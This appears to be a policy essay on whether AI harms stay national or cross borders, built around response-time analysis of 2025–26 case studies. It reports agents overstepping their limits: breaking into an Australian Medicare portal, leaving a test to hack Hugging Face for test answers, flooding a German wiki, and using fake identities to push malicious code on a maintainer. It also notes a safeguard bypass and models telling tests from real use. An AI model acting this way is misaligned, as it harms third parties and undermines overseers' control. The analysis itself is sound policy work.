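# Will AI harms stay local, and can policy adapt in time if they cross borders?

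## What makes an AI harm local, and what makes it cross borders?

Companies in a handful of countries build most of the world's advanced AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. In 2024, the United States produced 64.5% of notable models and China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). But the law is mostly national. People harmed by an AI system will usually turn to the courts, regulators or police in their own country, and what those institutions can do depends a good deal on where the harm started and how far it spreads.

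Some people expect AI harms to stay within single countries, where national law deals with them, often late and clumsily, and other countries learn from the mistakes. Others expect harms to spread between countries faster than governments can agree on a response.

Whether harms stay local matters because local and cross-border harms call for different policy. If harms stay local, reactive policy (rules that governments make after they have observed a harm) is workable and may well be better, since lawmakers can see what they are trying to fix. International agreements would then mostly be a drawback. Bengio and colleagues point out that they limit national sovereignty and leave less room to try out different rules in different places. Negotiating them can also drag on. If harms cross borders quickly, reactive policy comes after the damage. Precautionary policy (rules that governments make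 before they have observed a harm, because it might occur) would then help, as would at least some standing preparation. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action on thin evidence can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for good evidence can leave people exposed. The dilemma is worse because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

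### Three kinds of reach

A harm is contained if a single country can stop and repair it with its own laws and agencies, however serious it is at home. A harm is cross-border if it arises in one country from AI built, run or misused in another, or if it spreads between countries. These definitions overlap because so much AI comes from abroad. If a hiring tool built in California does harm in Poland, the harm has a foreign origin, but Polish authorities can ban the tool and make the Polish employer pay. When a country can both stop and repair a harm alone, the harm counts as contained, even if the AI came from abroad.

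That hiring tool is an example of repeated harm. Suppose the software marks down women's applications and employers in thirty countries use it. The harm is in a sense global, but Norway can remedy it within its own borders without waiting for Brazil to act. Repeated harm has probably become more common as AI has become more concentrated, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a fault in one model can spread to all the products that depend on it. Thirty regulators may therefore face the same problem at the same time, and they would benefit from sharing what they learn.

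Sent harm starts in one country and affects another. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running code or using websites, may enter a computer system abroad, as an OpenAI agent did when it breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. The affected country can fix the vulnerability and warn the people whose data was exposed, but it needs help from someone in the country where the harm started to switch off the agent, read its logs or question its operators.

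Another kind of harm spreads by itself or cannot be undone. The standard example is a pathogen that someone designs with the help of AI. Once people carry it across borders, the state where it began has no more power to recall it than any other state, and even a country with excellent public health is exposed to its neighbours' failures. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, shares one of these properties, because its developer cannot recall the copies. Releasing the model is not itself a harm, but if it turns out to be dangerous, no single government can withdraw it.

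Whether an AI harm crosses borders doesn't depend on its size. A government that used a faulty model to judge disability claims could ruin a hundred thousand households with no effect outside the country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. That harmed only one man, but it raised the questions of which country's courts had jurisdiction and which country's law applied.

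Tran counts an AI harm as cross-border if its impacts, scale or causal chain extends beyond one state, and expects such harms to grow more frequent because AI supply chains are inherently international. The definition is so wide that the forecast is nearly bound to come true, since almost any fault in an American model used abroad will qualify. The forecast is less useful for judging whether the country concerned can cope. In another of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives wrong health advice. The local government can stop the harm by taking the chatbot off the market, but liability remains a cross-border problem because it is unsettled whether patients could recover anything from the American developer.

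### When a national problem calls for international rules

As a rough guide, contained harms need national rules and cross-border harms need international ones, but this is too simple. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare et al., 2024) starts from the premise that international cooperation is complex and costly and that many AI issues don't require it. It then names four factors that give states a reason to cooperate anyway.

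Some AI harms are cross-border externalities, meaning they fall on people in other countries who had no part in the decisions that caused them. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to third parties, and governments may do the same for harm abroad. The state that hosts an AI developer collects the taxes and would bear the cost of strict supervision. If the developer's agents break into hospital systems on another continent, the patients there do not vote in that state's elections.

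In regulatory arbitrage, firms relocate to escape stricter rules. A developer whose home country requires safety tests before release could move its legal seat to a country that requires none and keep selling the same model online to the same customers. The stricter country would lose jobs while still being exposed to the model's risks. Even if no firm moves, a legislature that expects firms to leave may never pass the law. States can also exploit differences in rules deliberately. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe countries and companies as strategic actors that use regulation to protect their interests, and think that the literature on ideal AI rules has overlooked this.

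Uneven governance capacity means that some states can supervise AI and others cannot. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms that developers trained on data from rich countries. The algorithms misdiagnose patients across the Global South, whose skin tones and disease profiles were missing from the data. In principle, this is repeated harm that any health ministry could stop by banning the product. But the ministry has to discover the error first, and most governments, Oweke says, have limited insight into how foreign developers build these systems. So the same harm may be contained in a country with a strong regulator and continue for years in a country without one.

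Interoperability is how well national rules fit together. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards for AI, describes a system that one jurisdiction classes as low risk and another as high risk, so its developer has to repeat assessments and is unsure what the law requires. This is mostly a burden on trade, but mismatched rules become a safety problem when they stop protective measures from working across borders. For instance, one country might make developers put a hidden mark in AI-generated video that platforms in a neighbouring country cannot read.

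Of the four factors, only externalities require harm to cross a border. The other three can make a harm an international matter even when it stays within one country. National law may therefore not be enough even if AI harms are local. For example, every country may be afraid to regulate alone.

Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international governance in five:

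- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power on which AI runs
- content provenance, meaning marks and records that show where a picture or text came from
- model evaluations, or tests of what a model can do
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

They found the benefits lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that collaborated on the paper, concludes in its own summary that countries should govern these four areas nationally or with less internationalisation.

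The rating for bias mitigation is unsurprising, given the hiring tool. The rating for chip distribution is more surprising because chips are shipped across borders in bulk, but the ratings concern the benefit of governing something jointly, not whether it crosses borders. Bengio and colleagues restated the framework's four factors in 2026, although this is weak corroboration because Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the later work and co-wrote the earlier one. The framework's larger limitation, for the choice between the two scenarios, is that none of the four factors concerns time, so it does not distinguish an externality that builds up over forty years from one that arrives overnight.

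### The duty not to harm other states

International law already has a rule on harm that crosses from one state into another. It dates back to a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose smoke damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, set out the modern rule for environmental harm in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The standard is due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm, including passing and enforcing laws, but it does not have to guarantee the result. The duty grows stricter as the harm becomes more probable and more serious, and it is stricter for capable states than for poor ones. States may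 not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay, and sometimes they must also notify and consult the countries at risk.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The nearest precedent is computer security, where UN members have accepted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) explains that the norm applies when a state is aware of such an act or has been notified of it in good faith, and that it creates no duty to monitor everything on the country's networks. States still disagree about whether anything in this field binds them. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) applies due-diligence obligations to states' use of AI, but the general theory is unfinished. The International Law Commission, the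 UN body that develops and codifies such rules, took up due diligence as a separate topic only in 2025. Its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, has said the central question is whether states have a general duty not to harm other states, or only a standard of care attached to particular duties. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, called due diligence one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law.

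The environmental version of the rule would be demanding for a government whose territory hosts a large AI developer, because such a government is usually rich and well informed. Under the computer-security version, the government would often have no duty to act until somebody noticed the harm and told it.

### Response time and harm window

Noticing and telling take time, and so does everything after them. Response time, R, is the time from the start of a harm until measures against it take effect. It has five parts:

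R = detection + notification + decision + agreement + implementation

When the agent breaks into a foreign computer system, someone has to discover the intrusion (detection) and inform the authorities in both countries (notification). A government has to choose what to do (decision), get the consent or help of anyone else it needs (agreement), and carry out the measure (implementation). The harm window, W, is the time from when this harm starts until it is widespread or irreversible.

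Reacting after the fact is enough if R is shorter than W, or if R is longer but the loss in the meantime is tolerable and repairable.

Suppose, for illustration, that regulators need 12 months to detect the bias in the hiring tool, 1 to notify the responsible agency, 8 to decide, no time to reach agreement with other countries, and 6 to implement a ban. R is 27 months. If the tool was in wide use after 12 months, R exceeds W and the reaction comes too late. But a court can order compensation and employers can reopen applications, so many people would accept the loss, though perhaps not the applicants. For a pathogen, suppose detection takes 3 weeks, notification 1, decision 2, agreement 8 and implementation 6. R is 20 weeks. If the outbreak is beyond control after 10 weeks, the reaction fails, and nobody can reverse the deaths. Instant agreement between governments would remove the delay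 people complain about most, but the reaction would still fail because the other four steps take 12 weeks.

The kind of reach mainly changes the middle and last terms of the sum. For repeated harm, the agreement term is close to zero. For sent harm, notification has to cross a border, and at least one foreign government or company has to cooperate. For spreading harm, many governments have to act, and the measures work only as fast as the slowest country whose action is needed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes thresholds for identifying incidents whose containment needs cross-border coordination, so that governments could skip the agreement step for the rest.

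Tran uses a grid from the political scientist Louis Pauly, which sorts risks by complexity and by the time available for an effective response. Financial crises are complex and urgent, while environmental degradation is as complex but slow. Comparing R with W adds the question of whether existing institutions can act within that time.

The sum is approximate. It overstates R when steps overlap, and governments can take some steps in advance, for example by agreeing today on what they will do if a stated event occurs. W can also change, since a developer can shut off access to a model it serves from its own computers, but not to one whose weights it has published. Nobody knows either number before the event, so in practice we compare two ranges, which may overlap. Past responses give some evidence about R, but estimates of W for a harm that has not happened yet have to come from models, analogies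 and argument.

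## Have AI incidents crossed borders so far, and how fast did governments respond?

The two best-known public counts of AI incidents differ by a factor of about twelve. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of press reports, had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. In early December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,565 entries. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

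Most of the gap comes from differences in what counts as an entry. Editors at the AI Incident Database choose what goes in. The OECD uses software to scan the news and write entries, and it also lists hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entries for 1 and 2 December include three in which nobody had been harmed: Elon Musk warning that AI could end humanity, the Swiss financial regulator warning about cyberattacks, and the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes.

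The AI Incident Database is growing. Its editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and 148 between May and July. TechRound (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 346, and Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Atherton warns against inferring from the entries that AI harm is growing at about the same pace. About fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed some AI-generated election videos and then worked backwards through the local press. Other entries record old incidents, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

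Calculating a rate of harm requires both the number of harms and the number of occasions for harm, such as conversations, car journeys or agent runs. Press-based collections don't count the occasions, and their count of harms depends on what journalists hear about and what editors have time for. The OECD divides incidents by the volume of AI news instead. Incidents have fallen as a share of that news, but the share reflects news coverage more than safety. Severe cases may also be missing. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, collects cases of agents overstepping their instructions, mostly from public reports. METR says in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

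The collections are more useful for showing what kinds of harm occur. Atherton sorts the 148 entries by theme, not by how far the harm spread, but judging roughly from the titles, most look like repeated harm. Lawyers file briefs with invented citations, robotaxis drive into floods, pupils make fake nude pictures of classmates, and police arrest the wrong person after a false facial recognition match. The same failures occur in many countries, and each country's courts, schools and regulators can handle its own cases. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents.

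Harm sent across borders is concentrated in two of Atherton's groups, scams (27 entries) and influence operations (25). In one case, someone defrauded a Filipino domestic worker with a purported deepfake of the Crown Prince of Dubai. In another, Facebook pages run from Bangladesh shared AI-generated images against data centres. The two groups make up 35% of the batch, but many of their entries are domestic, including most of the Kosovo videos. Other scams may have crossed borders unnoticed, because victims often never learn where the fraudster was. None of Atherton's ten groups is for harm that spreads by itself.

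The counts also include almost no information about response times, so we need to look at individual cases. Five from the past year have enough detail to be useful.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, runs inside the social network X. In December 2025, it began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including minors. Users uploaded photographs of real people and told Grok to undress them.

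The major jurisdictions reacted within days, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), but they did quite different things:

- Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok outright.
- In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act.
- French authorities extended an inquiry that was already open and searched X's Paris offices.
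- India asked for reports on compliance.
- Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images and threatened to take it to court otherwise.
- The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools.
- In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

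xAI responded by blocking such images in the places where they were illegal. Users in other places could go on making them.

Just Security calls this a failure of the global response. That seems too harsh for countries with a suitable law, because they could get the function switched off for their own users without a treaty or anyone else's consent. In that respect, Grok was repeated harm, and the national remedy worked, though late. But a national block restrains only that country's users, and the people in the pictures may live elsewhere. Despite Indonesia's ban on Grok, a man in a country without a suitable law could still upload a photograph of a woman in Jakarta, and the result could still reach her family and employer.

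Even a reaction within days was slow compared with the harm. If "thousands" of images an hour means at least two thousand, a week's delay allows at least 336,000, and nobody can reliably recall an image once it has been shared. The courts have been slower still. New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk, xAI and X appeared in the OECD monitor on 1 December 2026, about a year after the images began. The state alleges that the companies ignored repeated warnings and that the images included real New Mexico children.

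### The Medicare statistics portal

With Grok, everybody could see the harm. In Australia, nobody in the affected country knew about it for twelve weeks.

The case has an unusually good paper trail, because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. In Australian time, the events ran as follows:

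- **19 June** (18 June in the United States): The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had noted the breach internally, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
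- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox that takes security tip-offs from the public. This was day 84, counting the day of the breach as the first.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff found the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September:** After the weekend, they began to check whether the vulnerability was real. Repairs were also under way.
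- **15 September:** They confirmed it.
- **19 September:** By now, nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

The agent got limited information from the Medicare portal. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It also retrieved aggregate health statistics, some of them non-public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Much of this rests on OpenAI's own review, but the portal exists to give researchers aggregate figures, and the government also called the impact relatively minor. The government still started a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency.

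The agent breached one system, though early reports made the incident sound larger. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent might also have interacted with the websites of the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, then called those contacts "entirely normal" and said the agent had accessed only public information. That description is a little generous, because according to a later account the agent also tried and failed to access the Institute's non-public data.

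Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and objected to the use of a public mailbox. The company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That gap was at least 29 days. The Australians confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email arrived, including a weekend, although they had OpenAI's findings to start from. The agent is not known to have done further damage in the meantime, but the vulnerability it had used stayed open all summer to anyone else who found it, and OpenAI knew about it for weeks before its owner did.

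### Hugging Face and OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI was searching its old agent runs because of a more serious breach in July. It had been testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately off, when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first warning to 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when an alert flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised internal service offline and fixed some weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

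Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, that the company had informed the police, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not look more closely until a further alert on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

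The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets, several service credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

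This case is only marginally cross-border, since both companies are American, though developers all over the world depend on the platform. It is more useful as a best case for the speed of response. The victim had expert staff and AI-assisted monitoring, and the company responsible was friendly, already a customer, and under the same legal system. It still took a week after the intrusion ended to establish whose agents had done it. A hospital in another country would probably have needed longer.

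Safeguards also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. It says this reduced days of analysis to hours.

The breach led OpenAI to publish other cases. Its disclosure page listed 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dated from January and most from May or June, and OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website, which OpenAI has not named, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June,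 and OpenAI noticed in September.

OpenAI says these are individual instances that do not show how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The count of 19 therefore has the same weakness as the press counts, and OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish. Other developers have had similar trouble. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

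Outsiders have sometimes been the first to report AI incidents that crossed borders. In September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The damage to the nearly abandoned website was slight, but the harm crossed from the United States to Germany in public, and the researchers, rather than the German authorities or OpenAI, pieced together what had happened. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events.

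### The British test runs

A government made a similar mistake in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the state, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

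In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

Agents overstepped their limits in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but users of a commercial product would not see that rate. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, though some agents overstepped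 even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not 19 independent events.

The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged odd traffic leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute worked with GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and warn the users they had contacted. It disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Its investigation found no real-world harm.

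The institute could respond quickly, within an hour, because the people who saw the problem also controlled the machines and needed no permission or foreign help. But the agents had already been active for up to three days, since nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. The institute concedes that it made its judgement about open internet access when models were weaker and did not revisit it quickly enough.

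### The June suspension of Anthropic's models

Six weeks before those tests, the US government made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5. This was the fastest government measure among the five cases, and the only one taken before any known harm.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted security partners, had fewer. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply, and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It explained at the end of the month, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real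 time.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But the government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so the account of its exact terms and reasons comes from the company that had to obey it.

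A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms for ordinary programmers. The government allowed some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

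So one government cut off users worldwide from a leading AI model within hours, without asking any other government. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that international agreement is too slow. Stopping a harm that depends on a model running on an American company's computers does not always require a treaty, because the United States can order the company to stop.

There are two reasons to be less encouraged. First, the Commerce Department cannot switch off Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was among those able to reproduce the demonstration. Second, fast unilateral action can be wrong. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed a product that Anthropic says had hundreds of millions of users, over a capability that was already widely available. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the government has not published evidence that would rebut it. The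 British tests did not vindicate the order either, because the agents in those tests acted on their own with the filters off, whereas the US government was worried about people getting round Fable 5's filters.

### Which step took longest

The table divides each response time, R, into its five parts. For the June suspension, R is measured from the models' release because no harm had begun.

| Case | Detection | Notification | Decision | Agreement | Implementation | Slowest part |
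|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Short; the images were public | Short | Days in major jurisdictions | No joint measure | Country by country | Agreement |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days, plus 1.5 until staff saw the email | About 4 days | Not needed | Repairs under way by 14 September | Detection, then notification |
| Hugging Face | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI to find the link | Same day | Same day | Not needed | Began the same day | Detection by OpenAI |
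| British test runs | Up to 3 days | Minutes | Under an hour | Not needed | Within the same hour | Detection |
| June suspension | At most 3 days from release to order | Included in the 3 days | Included in the 3 days | Not needed | Same day | Not separable |

Diplomacy, the usual worry about cross-border harm, caused no delay in the three cases where agents escaped. In the Medicare case, 83 of the 88 days between the breach and its confirmation passed before OpenAI sent the email, so a treaty that made governments decide faster would have changed almost nothing. Requiring the company to email someone responsible for reading such reports on the day it understood what had happened would have saved about a month, and better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved nearly two months.

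R starts when the harm starts, so the table leaves out the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. This omission favours OpenAI, because the company's staff saw the alert but judged it unimportant. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented the breach. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

In four of the five cases, a single government or company could stop the activity alone, so they didn't test how quickly governments can agree and aren't evidence that agreement is easy. Grok is the only case in which a joint measure would clearly have helped, and governments never adopted one, although hardly anybody defends sexual images of children. This fits the distinction between sent and spreading harm. With sent harm, finding the source and telling the victim can take up nearly all the time. Agreement may well become the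 slowest step if a harm spreads, but there is no example yet to measure.

AI harms have already crossed borders. An agent in an American company's test broke into an Australian government server, other agents filled a German wiki, and a chatbot produced abusive images for users in many countries at once.

Grok's images seriously harmed a great many people, but the national blocks show that individual countries could stop much of that harm. The breaches by agents are not known to have exposed patient records or disrupted any essential service. They matter mostly because of a forecast that the same behaviour could do more damage with a more sensitive target or a more capable model.

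Larger damage may be coming from people who use AI as a tool. The OECD monitor's entries for early December include an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations, compromised 125,000 documents and temporarily shut down some public services. They also include an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, probably AI-assisted, that disrupted welfare and pension services. If the attackers were abroad, both attacks sent harm across a border on a much larger scale than the Medicare breach. But software wrote these entries from news articles, and they don't give the attackers' location or show how much difference AI made.

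## Why might AI harms stay contained?

Most recorded AI incidents look like ones a single country can handle with its own courts and regulators. Some people expect that to remain true even if AI becomes far more capable. They point out that organisations are slow to put AI to serious use, that a few companies control the strongest models, that defenders have AI too, and that the worst misuse takes more than knowledge. These factors limit different harms, so one can fail while the others still work.

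### Organisations change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society at the pace electricity and the internet did, over decades, which gives people and institutions time to adjust.

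"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of AI into steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, people decide to use the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each step takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

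Progress is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data. But their development has taken over two decades because developers could not safely test the cars everywhere at once.

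Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If so, slow adoption helps contain harm, and most harm will occur in hospitals, banks, schools and police forces, which are already subject to national law. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice can still be sued for malpractice and is still bound by a professional code. Doctors have also been cautious. About 12% told the American Medical Association in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Regulators can also add rules after an accident. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and US regulators then introduced circuit breakers that pause trading.

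People disagree about how slowly AI is being adopted. Bengio and colleagues write that it has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. But PCs were expensive, and much of the AI use was light, taking up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in 2024. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

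Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and use has grown a good deal since. Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives a newer reason to expect slow adoption. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check all its work. That checking catches many errors before they reach a patient or a customer.

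But in 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of these models jumped. With a single release, one company changed what hundreds of millions of people were using. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deployment is now instantaneous, but reply that deployment isn't diffusion. That seems right for benefits, because a hospital gains little until it has changed how its staff work. But some harms, such as people using Grok to undress strangers in photos, need only deployment, because nobody has to change how they work first.

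The biggest gap in the argument concerns attackers. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that many bottlenecks stand between AI's capabilities and its impacts, both good and bad. But he and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect biased hiring, medical errors and lost jobs to arrive gradually and under national law, but little reason to expect the same of fraud or hacking.

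It doesn't cover accidents inside AI companies either. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was not a product that any customer had adopted. This counts against the view that risks arise at deployment, unless "deployment" includes a developer's own use.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more general objection that AI's impacts may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct, and Narayanan partly agrees. He says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. Even then, he expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to remain. Clinical trials of a new medicine often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and would still be needed if AI designed the molecule. This is a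 good point about cures, but it doesn't apply to criminal uses of AI that require no clinical trials.

### A few companies can change or withdraw their models

Most of the strongest models run on their developers' own computers, and customers use them over the internet. The developer can retrain a model, add a filter or shut it off, and the change reaches every customer at once. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to write to the owners and wait for them to visit a garage. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models worldwide on the day the US government told it to suspend foreign access.

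Developers can also hold a model back. Anthropic published 245 pages on the capabilities of its cybersecurity model Mythos but deemed the model too dangerous for public release, according to TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That year, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, though most of these plans are voluntary.

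This control shortens the last part of the response time, R. In the example of the biased hiring tool, regulators needed 27 months, including six to implement a ban. If the developer could correct the model in a day, R would fall to about 21 months. That would help, but regulators would still need 12 months to detect the bias, 1 to notify the responsible agency and 8 to decide what to do. A developer also has to notice a harm before it can withdraw a model over it, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach in its own records. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

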